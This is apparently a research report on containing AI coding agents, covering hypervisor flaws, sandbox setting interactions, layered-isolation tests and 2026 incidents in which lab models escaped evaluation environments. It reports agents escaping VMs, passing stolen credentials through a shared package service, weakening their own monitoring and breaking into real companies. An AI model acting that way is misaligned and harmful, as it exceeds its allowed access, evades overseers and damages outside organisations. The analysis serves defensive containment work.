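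In 2026, researchers disclosed at least three more serious flaws in KVM's shadow paging code, which maintains the combined memory tables. Roy (2026) announced the first in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*. Two Amazon engineers had found it by fuzzing, or feeding the code large numbers of unusual inputs. The second became known as Januscape. The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed the third, Zapscape (The Hacker News, 2026).

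| Flaw | Precondition | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 flaw | Any Intel or AMD guest with nesting on | Host crash or memory corruption, which might help an escape | Patch public on 29 March |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Administrator powers in a guest, with nesting on | Host crash, or attacker's code running on the host | Fixed kernels released on 4 July |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Kernel privileges in L1, with nesting on | Attacker's commands running on the host with full powers | Merged into Linux by August |

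Modern processors translate memory addresses for ordinary guests, so they don't normally need shadow paging. According to Roy's announcement, guests can reach the March flaw if nesting is on or the host has hardware translation turned off. Nesting therefore exposes the large, old shadow paging code to guests again. Januscape had been in that code since 2010, according to *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) from Cozystack, an open-source cloud platform.

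Three disclosures in six months make it hard to treat the exposure as theoretical, though they don't show that the code got worse, since people may have been looking harder.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warned that Januscape potentially exposed every virtual machine on an Intel server that supported nesting, even if the machine itself wasn't nested. An attacker could use nesting in one machine to take over the host, and then reach the others. Google patched L0 on its servers, so customers didn't have to act, and said it had seen no attacks.

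### Who controls L1 and L0

An attacker needs control of L1 to exploit most of these flaws, which an agent in L2 doesn't start with. The case for nesting is therefore strongest when the operator controls L1 and runs only trusted software there. On a rented server, the usual alternative is to run the agent in a container in L1. Moving it to L2 puts a hypervisor between the agent and the operator's other programs, which is probably a clear gain for the customer.

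The cloud company has a different problem, because it gives strangers control of L1. Public cloud customers have administrator powers inside their machines by default, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. Arnold (2026) warns in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that on an affected cloud that allows nesting, one customer could compromise another's machine. Customers of a cloud that did not allow nesting were safe from Januscape. So the customer who turns on nesting gets an extra layer of isolation, while the company and its other customers bear much of the added risk.

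Nesting isn't worth the risk when the agent controls L1. Suppose an operator gives an agent administrator privileges in a virtual machine and leaves nesting on, perhaps because the agent's work includes testing virtual machines. The agent can then attack the nesting code in L0 without first escaping an inner virtual machine. If the agent doesn't need nesting, the operator should turn it off.

The choice is closer for an operator who owns the hardware, since they can run the agent in a single virtual machine with nesting off. Suppose an agent would escape that machine in 1% of attempts, and turning nesting on raised L0's miss rate to 5%. L1's hypervisor would then have to stop 80% of attempts for the nested arrangement to be as safe as the single machine. The required share is actually higher, because an agent that has broken out of L2 is more likely than average to break out of L1 as well.

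If L0 and L1 both run KVM, a single KVM flaw could defeat both layers. Januscape could do this only if L1 also offered nesting to L2, so the operator should turn nesting off in L1. EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a European research-computing network, tells administrators to treat any virtual machine that needs nesting as a host. L1 therefore needs its own patches, even if the cloud company has already fixed L0.

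### Where nesting is unavailable

Some sandboxes use very small virtual machines that start quickly. Firecracker, an open-source program for running them, creates each one through KVM and confines it further with a companion program called the jailer, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). On a rented server without nested virtualization, KVM has no virtualization hardware to use, so Firecracker cannot start its machines. It also cannot start them from inside an unprivileged container, which, Arnold notes, lacks the permissions to start virtual machines with KVM.

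The strongest alternative is to move the sandbox to a physical server, or to a rented one that offers nesting. Another is to run a virtual machine entirely in software, which would keep the agent's kernel separate but be considerably slower. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues mention earlier work that ran a software-only hypervisor inside an ordinary virtual machine, but consider this less efficient than letting both levels use the hardware. A container would be faster than a software-only virtual machine but would put the agent back on L1's kernel.

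Firecracker depends on KVM, so any fallback has to come from the software that launches it. That software can either fail open or fail closed, as Claude Code can when its process sandbox cannot start. If it falls back to a container without a warning, the operator may still believe that each agent has its own virtual machine.

Januscape shows how this could happen suddenly. When the flaw became public on 6 July, many systems had no patched kernel yet, and the standard advice was to turn nesting off. According to Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026), this was the only way to reduce exposure on Talos Linux that day, and it was not possible for some set-ups. Arnold warned that turning nesting off might disrupt legitimate work. It protects L0 but also removes the hardware support that L2 depends on. A launcher that fails open would then move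 agents from their own kernels onto a shared one. A launcher that fails closed would stop them until the patch arrived, which is inconvenient but seems clearly better for an untrusted agent.

### Tests with GPT-5.6-Cyber

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published tests of how well a virtual machine contains a capable agent. The agent used GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security research. OpenAI had used the model to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

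Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes four rounds in which an agent tried to break out of a virtual machine. Three were against KVM with QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's devices, and one was against Firecracker. A researcher told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to escape the virtual machine and read a particular file.

| Target | Outcome |
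|---|---|
| QEMU/KVM on the researcher's usual Debian 12 machine | The agent used Januscape and crashed the host after about an hour, without a clean escape |
| The same machine with Debian's latest kernel | The agent escaped through publicly known or already fixed flaws that Debian 12 still contained |
| A minimal QEMU built from the latest source code | The agent escaped, mostly through previously unknown flaws |
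| Firecracker | The agent crashed the host but did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but two is a fairer count because the first round ended in a crash. Even so, that crash would have taken down every other virtual machine on the host.

The set-up favoured the agent in some ways. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, which could have let it cheat, although the researcher planned to check the final exploit for cheating. The host also had its protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable, so the missing protections probably did not decide the result. A person had to restart the machine after crashes. The tests used one computer and one round per configuration, so they show what the agent could do but not how often it would escape.

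Besides Firecracker, AppArmor also held, in a small example of one layer stopping what a separate layer had let through. The agent found a known flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor's limits on that service kept the agent from reaching the file.

Firecracker's result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test, and Trail of Bits says the agent might have escaped with more time. The agent crashed the host through Linux kernel flaws that already had fixes, so an up-to-date kernel might have prevented the crash. Firecracker has also had flaws of its own. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one that could let an administrator inside the virtual machine crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. The earlier AWS bulletin described a flaw in the jailer, the second line of defence, that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

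Trail of Bits' results suggest that a second layer of the same virtualization software would add little protection, though it did not test nested machines. If L0 and L1 both ran the same outdated Debian software, an agent that had escaped one could probably reuse much of its work to escape the other. Running Firecracker inside a QEMU/KVM machine would make the layers less alike, but both would still depend on KVM.

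The company recommends hypervisors that expose little code to the guest, such as Firecracker, and Linux distributions that deliver security fixes quickly. It also advises operators to remove network access, credentials and features that the agent does not need, to log and actively monitor what it does, to limit how long it can run, and to give it a fresh environment each time. The time limit may be especially useful, since the agent spent about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches before it found one that worked.

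## Settings in one layer that switch off another

An ordinary setting in one containment layer can switch off another, even when every component works as designed. Claude Code is a useful example because its documentation describes many of these effects.

Its defences around a shell command are permission rules, an action gate, file isolation and a network proxy. The last two belong to the process sandbox. Permission rules list actions to allow, deny or ask about. If no rule settles the matter, the action gate decides. In manual mode a person answers a prompt, and in auto mode a second language model, the classifier, reviews the action. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

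According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code first applies the rules, then lets through read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and sends only what remains to the classifier. Actions covered by an allow rule therefore never reach the classifier.

| Setting | What the user gains | Protection lost | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-allow for sandboxed commands | Far fewer prompts | Review of most sandboxed commands | `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` set to `false` |
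| Allow rule for a command | No repeated prompts for a familiar tool | Review, and also the sandbox if Claude retries the command outside it | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false`, which restores the sandbox |
| Bypassing permission prompts | Uninterrupted work | Prompts, and most of the network limit | `strictAllowlist` set to `true`, which restores the network limit |
| Custom proxy | Inspection and logging of traffic | Built-in domain lists and related checks | The same rules, rebuilt in the custom proxy |
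| File isolation off | Commands can write anywhere | File limits, and possibly the network limit on later runs | `filesystem.disabled` set to `false`, with `allowWrite` for individual folders |

### When the sandbox replaces the prompt

According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's manual, turning on Claude Code's sandbox in a settings file also turns on auto-allow mode unless the user chooses otherwise. In this mode, Claude Code runs most shell commands without asking, provided they run inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore replaces most permission prompts, though some users presumably turn it on expecting to keep them.

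In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its editing tool changes a file. With auto-allow on, a sandboxed shell command can change the same file without a prompt, so someone who chose manual mode to review every edit can miss some.

Deny rules still block sandboxed commands, and an ask rule that names a command, such as `git push`, still produces a prompt. But Claude Code normally skips an ask rule that covers all shell commands if the command is sandboxed. According to the May 2026 version of the manual, ask rules applied only to commands that couldn't run in the sandbox, so the same rule has given different protection in different versions. In auto mode, the classifier still reviews some sandboxed commands, including any that request extra domains.

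### An allow rule that also lifts the sandbox

When Claude retries a failed command outside the sandbox in manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so the command runs with the user's full access without a prompt.

Suppose a developer gets tired of approving curl, a common tool for sending web requests, and writes a rule that allows it. Inside the sandbox, the rule does limited harm because the proxy still checks each domain. But if the proxy refuses a domain and Claude retries outside the sandbox, the same rule lets the request reach any domain. This combination is particularly bad because the rule then allows commands that the sandbox has just blocked.

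By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any shell command, or any program written in a language such as Python.

Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would keep "the commands most capable of causing damage" from reaching the classifier. Narrower rules still apply, and Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete. The curl rule isn't one of the kinds listed, so it presumably still applies in auto mode.

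Strict sandbox mode, the setting in the table, stops all these retries. A user who sometimes needs a retry can instead write an ask rule for unsandboxed retries, and that rule takes precedence over allow rules.

Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it in strict mode. Anthropic warns that if an excluded command acts on a file in the project folder, Claude can edit the file and then run the command with the user's full access. Letting Claude write to the project folder is fairly safe while everything that uses those files runs in the sandbox, but much less safe once something outside it reads them.

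### Who decides about an unknown domain

The proxy's list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command tries to reach a domain that isn't on the list, the permission mode determines who decides whether to allow it. In the mode that bypasses prompts, Claude Code allows the connection without asking, unless the domain is on the deny list or the user or an administrator has locked the list of allowed domains.

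Turning off the prompts therefore also removes most of the network limit. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode. The mode is meant for isolated containers and virtual machines. A user who relies on the built-in sandbox instead would keep the file limits but lose most of the protection against data theft.

Permission rules can also widen the proxy's list. If a user permanently allows Claude's web-fetching tool to read a site, shell commands can reach that site too, although the proxy's list does not restrict the web-fetching tool. The user may have meant to allow only reading, but shell commands can also send data. After files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain, Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function on it.

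#### Replacing the proxy

A company that wants to inspect encrypted traffic can route traffic from commands through its own proxy instead of Claude Code's. Claude Code's domain lists, its prompts for new domains and its check for local addresses then stop applying to that traffic. The lists may still be in the settings file, so an administrator could easily assume they work.

The built-in proxy has two ports, and replacing only one with the company's proxy doesn't preserve the lists. A command can connect to either proxy, so it can use the company's to reach a domain that the built-in one would refuse.

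If the company only needs to forward traffic to a corporate proxy, Anthropic recommends the standard `HTTPS_PROXY` variable, because Claude Code then applies its own lists before forwarding anything. The built-in proxy normally refuses an approved hostname that leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine, but in this setup it skips that check because the corporate proxy looks up the address.

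### File isolation protects the other layers' settings

Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation and keep the network proxy, for cases where they care only about where commands connect. The manual calls file and network isolation "two independent layers" when it introduces this option, but then warns that with file isolation off, a command can change files that later commands run or read, including Claude Code's own settings, and so widen its access on the next run.

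File isolation normally blocks writes to the files that configure Claude Code, even inside the project folder, and permission to write to a folder does not override this. It therefore protects the settings of every other layer, which is easy to miss because it looks like a limit on ordinary files. Locking the domain list through company-managed settings reduces the risk from changes to these files, but the lock applies only to commands that run inside the sandbox.

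Claude Code ignores any request in a project's own settings to turn off file isolation, so a downloaded project cannot turn it off by itself.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that file isolation leaves credential files readable by default, so it depends in turn on the network proxy to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, already said that the sandbox needed both file and network isolation. The designers evidently knew that the layers relied on each other, so "independent" probably just means that a user can configure them separately.

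### Why separate switches do not make layers independent

A layer with its own switch can still miss more when another layer fails. Suppose the proxy misses 5% of attempts to send data out from inside the sandbox and all attempts from outside it. If one attempt in ten comes from a command that has escaped the sandbox, the proxy's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, nearly three times the 5% rate, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

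The layers also share a point of control, the main Claude Code process, which runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic says in its May 2026 account of its containment design that a persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command unsandboxed.

Claude Cowork originally avoided this problem by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop to the host. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is plausible for that code, but Anthropic separately moved local tool servers to the host, where the virtual machine no longer limits what they can do.

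Settings files are another shared dependency. Some come with the project, so a stranger may have written them. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if the user had disabled them in their own settings. Any settings file could also redirect traffic to a custom proxy.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a project's settings contained a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the prompt came too late to stop the command. Anthropic's fix was to delay reading project settings until the user agrees.

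Agents can also weaken a layer. According to Zorz (2026) in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its coding agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring.

### ai-jail and the Docker socket

ai-jail is an open-source sandbox for coding agents. Its maintainer, akitaonrails (2026), in *AI-Jail*, describes how one convenience made four active layers irrelevant. The layers were bubblewrap, a kernel feature called Landlock that restricts access to files, a system-call filter, and limits on the computing resources an agent can use.

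Coding agents often use Docker to start a test database, so ai-jail gave them access to Docker's control socket, the channel through which programs send Docker instructions. Until July 2026, ai-jail did this automatically and without warning whenever the socket existed. But Docker's background service normally runs outside the sandbox with full administrator powers over the host, so anyone who can send it instructions effectively has those powers too. The four layers restricted the agent's own processes but not the Docker service.

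Access to the socket was therefore a common cause of failure, even though no layer had a flaw. Testing each layer on the agent's own actions would have found nothing wrong.

Version 1.16.0 of ai-jail turned the access off by default. Users who need it can switch it on, and the tool then warns them at launch that they are giving the agent administrator powers over the host. The maintainer had written in the documentation that the old default "favors usability", but now calls it a design mistake.

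The repair protects people who don't need Docker, but anyone who opts in to Docker still loses the protection of all four layers. The user who reported the problem, mdindoffer, proposed protecting them with a filter in front of Docker that would share only the folders the agent can already write to. akitaonrails is considering it for a later release.

Claude Code's users face a similar choice, since Docker does not work inside its sandbox. Anthropic advises them to exclude only the Docker commands they need from the sandbox. Those commands then run with the user's full access, but the user chose this, and the commands still go through the permission checks.

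### What the lost prompts were worth

Replacing approval prompts with a sandbox removes one layer of protection from most commands. Anthropic defends this by citing approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. If the prompts block very few harmful commands, replacing them with a firm boundary may increase total protection.

The best evidence comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding evaluation without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

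| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Both layers missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 9.5% if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) was about 0.09, and the maximum for two layers with these miss rates is 0.14. Adding a person to the classifier would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

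Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but even early in a session they refused only about 17%. This weakens the hope that people will review prompts carefully once a sandbox has made them rarer.

The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers weren't using their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, the gap is so large that neither problem seems likely to reverse it.

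Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

People seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more. They have shifted some of their oversight from answering prompts to stepping in while the agent works, so counting approvals alone understates how much they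 oversee it.

On the study's figures, replacing the testers with a sandbox is easy to justify for harms that the sandbox can stop, because it would need to stop only slightly more than 13.6% of dangerous commands to do better than they did. Anthropic adds that a defence that works only most of the time needs a firm boundary behind it. Single attempts to plant malicious instructions in its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attacks that could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time.

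The trade is much worse for harms that the sandbox permits, such as deleting unsaved work in the project folder or sending files to an approved domain, because removing the prompt loses a little protection that the sandbox doesn't replace. Ask rules can keep a prompt for the few commands involved, and auto mode's classifier can review many others. But in a test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic says replacing careful human review with the classifier is "arguably a regression".

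The case for the trade also depends on a firm sandbox boundary. If a tired user can approve an unsandboxed retry, the sandbox relies on the same prompts it was supposed to replace. Anyone who turns on auto-allow because prompts are unreliable should therefore also turn on strict sandbox mode and keep the list of excluded commands short.

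## Two sandboxes tested separately and together

In July 2026 the software company Red Hat ran two attacks against a coding agent's environment, first with one containment layer, then with a different one, then with both. Each layer alone let one attack through, but together they stopped both attacks.

The outer layer was Kata Containers, open-source software that runs each pod (the unit in which Kubernetes starts containers) in a small virtual machine. Red Hat sells Kata as part of OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes.

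The inner layer was OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents. According to NVIDIA, a program called the supervisor starts first inside each sandbox and then launches the agent with fewer privileges. OpenShell limits which files the agent can open, filters its requests to the kernel, and sends its traffic through a proxy that blocks any destination not on an approved list. The proxy also checks which program is connecting, so a policy can let one program reach GitHub and block another.

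### The two attacks

Red Hat set up three pods with the same container image, the same agent (OpenCode) and the same language model. One pod ran in Kata, one in OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside Kata.

The first attack was a data leak. Red Hat wrote a code patch whose description told the agent to send its environment variables, which can include access keys, to an attacker's server. The testers ran the leaking command themselves in each pod instead of relying on the model to follow the instruction, and a server they controlled recorded whatever arrived.

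The second attack used CVE-2026-31431, or Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. It lets an ordinary program change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the program is only allowed to read. Containers started from the same image on the same machine often share these copies, so a change made in one container can appear in another. Im (2026), whose team discovered the flaw, points out in *Copy Fail* that tools that scan disks miss the change because the file on disk stays the same.

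Red Hat had to determine whether damage stayed inside the attacked pod or crossed its boundary. The testers put a harmless marker file in the container image and tried to change it from each pod. They then started a fresh pod from the same image on the same machine, using the ordinary container software, and read the marker. If it had changed, the damage had crossed the boundary. The testers cleared the machine's cached files between tests so that damage from one could not affect the next.

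| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | OpenShell inside Kata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak over the network | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw (CVE-2026-31431) | Blocked | Damage reached another container | Blocked |

Red Hat labels the OpenShell-only failure "host compromised", although the testers changed only a harmless file. The label is still a fair description of the risk, because Im's team used the same flaw to take full control of a host.

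### Coverage without redundancy

For each attack, only one of the two layers made any difference. Kata doesn't inspect network traffic, so only OpenShell's proxy kept the data from reaching the attacker's server. OpenShell did not stop the kernel exploit, so only Kata protected the other containers. Together the layers covered both attacks, but the test showed no redundancy, because either attack would have succeeded without the one layer that stopped it. Red Hat describes the layers as complementary and doesn't claim that they are redundant.

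Pooling the two attacks would give a misleadingly good result. Each layer missed one of the two attacks, a miss rate of 50%, so if the layers were independent, their joint miss rate would be 25%. The actual joint miss rate was zero, which makes φ equal to −1, the best possible value. But φ is −1 because Red Hat chose one attack for each layer to stop, so it doesn't show how often the layers would fail together on a larger set of attacks.

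Kata's success against the kernel flaw also does not show that the virtual machine can contain a successful attack, because the attack had no effect even inside it. Red Hat attributes the attack's failure to the way Kata supplies files to the virtual machine, which does not expose the host's cached copies. It adds that if a similar attack did work inside, the damage would stay there because the virtual machine has its own kernel. This is a strong argument, and Im gives the same reason for listing Kata as an effective defence.

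The tests also ran the attacks one at a time, and a combined attack might get further. Suppose the agent uses an exploit that does work on the virtual machine's kernel. Red Hat notes that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share that kernel with the agent, so a kernel attack could corrupt them. The agent could then send out the credentials, which was the goal of the first attack, and Kata would let the traffic pass. The host would still be safe.

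NVIDIA has since made this harder. By November 2026, its *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* described an additional network restriction that the Kubernetes cluster applies from outside the sandbox. It blocks direct connections even if the agent gets around OpenShell's own controls. However, the restriction works only if the cluster's networking software enforces it, and Kubernetes does not check whether it does.

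### One kernel under three controls

OpenShell's file rules, system-call filter and network proxy restrict different things, so they can easily look like three independent layers. NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?* (2026), a marketing page, calls the file rules and system-call filter "independent mechanisms". A companion page, *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026), claims that container-escape techniques cannot bypass them.

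But all three controls depend on the same kernel. The kernel enforces the file rules and the filter directly. It also routes the agent's traffic to the proxy and stops the agent from tampering with the proxy's memory. In Red Hat's OpenShell-only pod, the flaw took effect with all three controls active. The file rules correctly allowed the agent's environment to read the marker file, and the flaw let it use that read access to change the file. The proxy had nothing to block, because the attack sent no network traffic. The shared kernel is therefore a common cause of failure, and adding more controls that rely on it would not remove the dependency.

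The filter depends on the kernel but can still block access to the faulty part of it. Red Hat says OpenShell could not reasonably have blocked the relevant interface, AF_ALG, because doing so would break encryption software. Im disagrees, writing that blocking AF_ALG stops the attack and that most production workloads don't need it, though operators should check their own software first. Red Hat's explanation also fits poorly with its advice to customers, because its *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* offers a way to disable the affected component until a fix arrives.

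So the filter failed because of what it permitted, and a stricter one would probably have worked. But filtering helps only with kernel functions that the agent can do without, and somebody has to block them before an attacker finds the flaw. A filter can't block the basic functions that every program uses to read files or manage memory.

NVIDIA appears to have tightened the filter since. Its security guide did not list AF_ALG among the blocked interfaces in June but did in November, so the current OpenShell would probably stop this attack by itself. If so, OpenShell inside Kata now has some redundancy against it that did not show up in the July test. A patched kernel would also stop the attack. Red Hat planned a fix for OpenShift 4.21, the version it tested, so the result is most relevant to the next unpatched kernel flaw.

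OpenShell's controls have also interfered with each other. In a code change, contributor johntmyers explained that a network setting called Allow had made OpenShell skip the entire system-call filter. An operator who only wanted to open the network would also have lost protection against dangerous system calls. The change kept most of the filter on in that mode.

### Whether Kata and OpenShell interfere

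Red Hat writes that "neither layer interferes with the other" because the layers operate at different levels and neither needs information about the other. The results fit this claim. OpenShell blocked the leak with and without Kata, and Kata blocked the kernel flaw with and without OpenShell.

But the tests cover only one attack per layer, with one outcome each, so they support the claim only for those two attacks. Repeating the same commands wouldn't help much, because the proxy applies a fixed rule and the flaw works reliably on a vulnerable kernel. Testing attacks whose outcome depends on OpenShell's other controls would be more useful.

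The file rules are the most obvious gap. They use Landlock, which needs kernel support, and inside Kata the relevant kernel is the virtual machine's. A similar project, kubefence, also runs a Landlock-based process sandbox inside Kata. Its *Troubleshooting* describes cases in which the inner sandbox fails because the virtual machine's kernel lacks Landlock support, and kubefence installs a suitable kernel to prevent this. This is interference because adding the virtual machine can disable a sandbox that would have worked on the host.

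The same problem could have gone unnoticed in Red Hat's test. According to NVIDIA's June guide, if the kernel lacked Landlock, OpenShell by default logged a serious warning and ran the agent without file rules. Those rules weren't needed to stop either attack, so the combined pod would have produced the same results without them. Red Hat says the rules were active in the OpenShell-only pod but doesn't say whether they were active in the combined one.

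Newer versions of OpenShell mostly fail closed. They require Landlock for a basic set of file rules and will not start without it. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShift*, OpenShell cannot start on OpenShift 4.16 to 4.18 because their kernels lack Landlock. An incompatible virtual machine would now be hard to miss, although OpenShell may still skip some of the operator's additional file rules by default.

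Srinivas (2026), an engineer at NVIDIA, which develops OpenShell, listed three of OpenShell's protective steps that a kernel might refuse: creating a separate network namespace and installing two system-call filters. On an ordinary Linux machine, a refusal stopped OpenShell from running. Srinivas proposed changing how OpenShell handles refusals inside outer sandboxes, including Kata. The proposal suggests that OpenShell sometimes needs information about the environment it runs in, contrary to Red Hat's explanation, but it doesn't prove that Kata refuses any of these steps.

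Combining the two sandboxes probably helps in one way, because Kata reduces a risk that OpenShell adds. Around the time of the test, OpenShell's default setup on Kubernetes gave the agent's container extra administrator powers, which the supervisor needed to build the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology*. The agent ran without these powers, but an attacker who took over the supervisor could have used them. Inside Kata, they act on the virtual machine's kernel rather than the host's, as they would in an ordinary container. By November, OpenShell no longer needed the extra powers on OpenShift.

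Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Kata as part of OpenShift, and in May it announced plans to add OpenShell to its AI platform. This is a reason to want independent trials, which Red Hat has made easier by publishing its configuration files and scripts.

### Trials that would say more

Red Hat calls running the leak command directly a stronger test than asking the model to run it, because the direct test starts from the assumption that the model's own defences have already failed. This is reasonable for testing whether the proxy blocks one request. But a real agent can try something else when a request is blocked, as the agent in Trail of Bits' tests did.

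The proxy's policy was also unusually strict because it approved only the model's server as a destination. Most coding agents also need to download packages and reach code repositories. Each added destination is another possible route for leaks, as Claude Cowork's approved domain was. OpenShell can inspect individual requests to a destination, but by default it logs those that break the rules and lets them through. A test with a more typical policy might therefore reveal leaks that Red Hat's did not.

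| Trial | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Try to open a forbidden file, with and without Kata | Whether OpenShell's file rules still work on the virtual machine's kernel |
| Exploit a flaw inside the virtual machine, then try to leak data | Whether one kernel flaw also removes the network limit |
| Repeat the July kernel attack with the current OpenShell | Whether the filter and the virtual machine now provide redundancy |
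| Let a model-driven agent keep trying to leak data under a typical policy | How well the proxy holds up against attempts that adapt |

Each trial should also run with neither layer, to confirm that the attack works without them. Red Hat did not include this condition in its three pods.

Testers also need to confirm that each layer is running. In a Red Hat bug report, de Dinechin describes Kata tests that seemed to pass only because a tool had silently switched to the ordinary container software when Kata failed. Such a switch is unlikely in Red Hat's July tests, because the kernel attack succeeded in the ordinary container but failed in both Kata pods. The leak test alone could not have revealed a switch, because OpenShell would have blocked the request whether or not Kata was running.

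## Escapes from AI laboratories' test environments in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each case, the people running the evaluation thought the model had no access to the open internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which some tasks may be impossible. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, according to OpenAI's August technical report. An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

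OpenAI ran each agent in a container on a virtual machine, and separate network controls blocked direct connections to the internet. Agents got software packages from Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI also used tools to monitor the research environment. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them.

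On 9 July an agent gained administrator privileges on the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The network controls blocked the connection, as designed. The agent then escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

From May, agents on unrelated tasks also used Artifactory to leave notes for each other. They did this without exploiting a flaw, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. Later notes included stolen credentials and ways to reach the internet, so each agent could start from what others had found. Artifactory was therefore a common cause of failure for the boundary around the agents and the boundary between them.

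It doesn't explain every incident, however. In May, agents in an unrelated workload had reached Hugging Face through a different service, which gave some jobs controlled access to web pages. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over one of OpenAI's own machines.

The monitors raised alarms, but the response was too weak. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to pass messages, and they advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know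 how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it. A monitor's miss rate should therefore include alarms that nobody acts on.

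### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 evaluation runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

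In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which had happened in January in another environment built by the same contractor.

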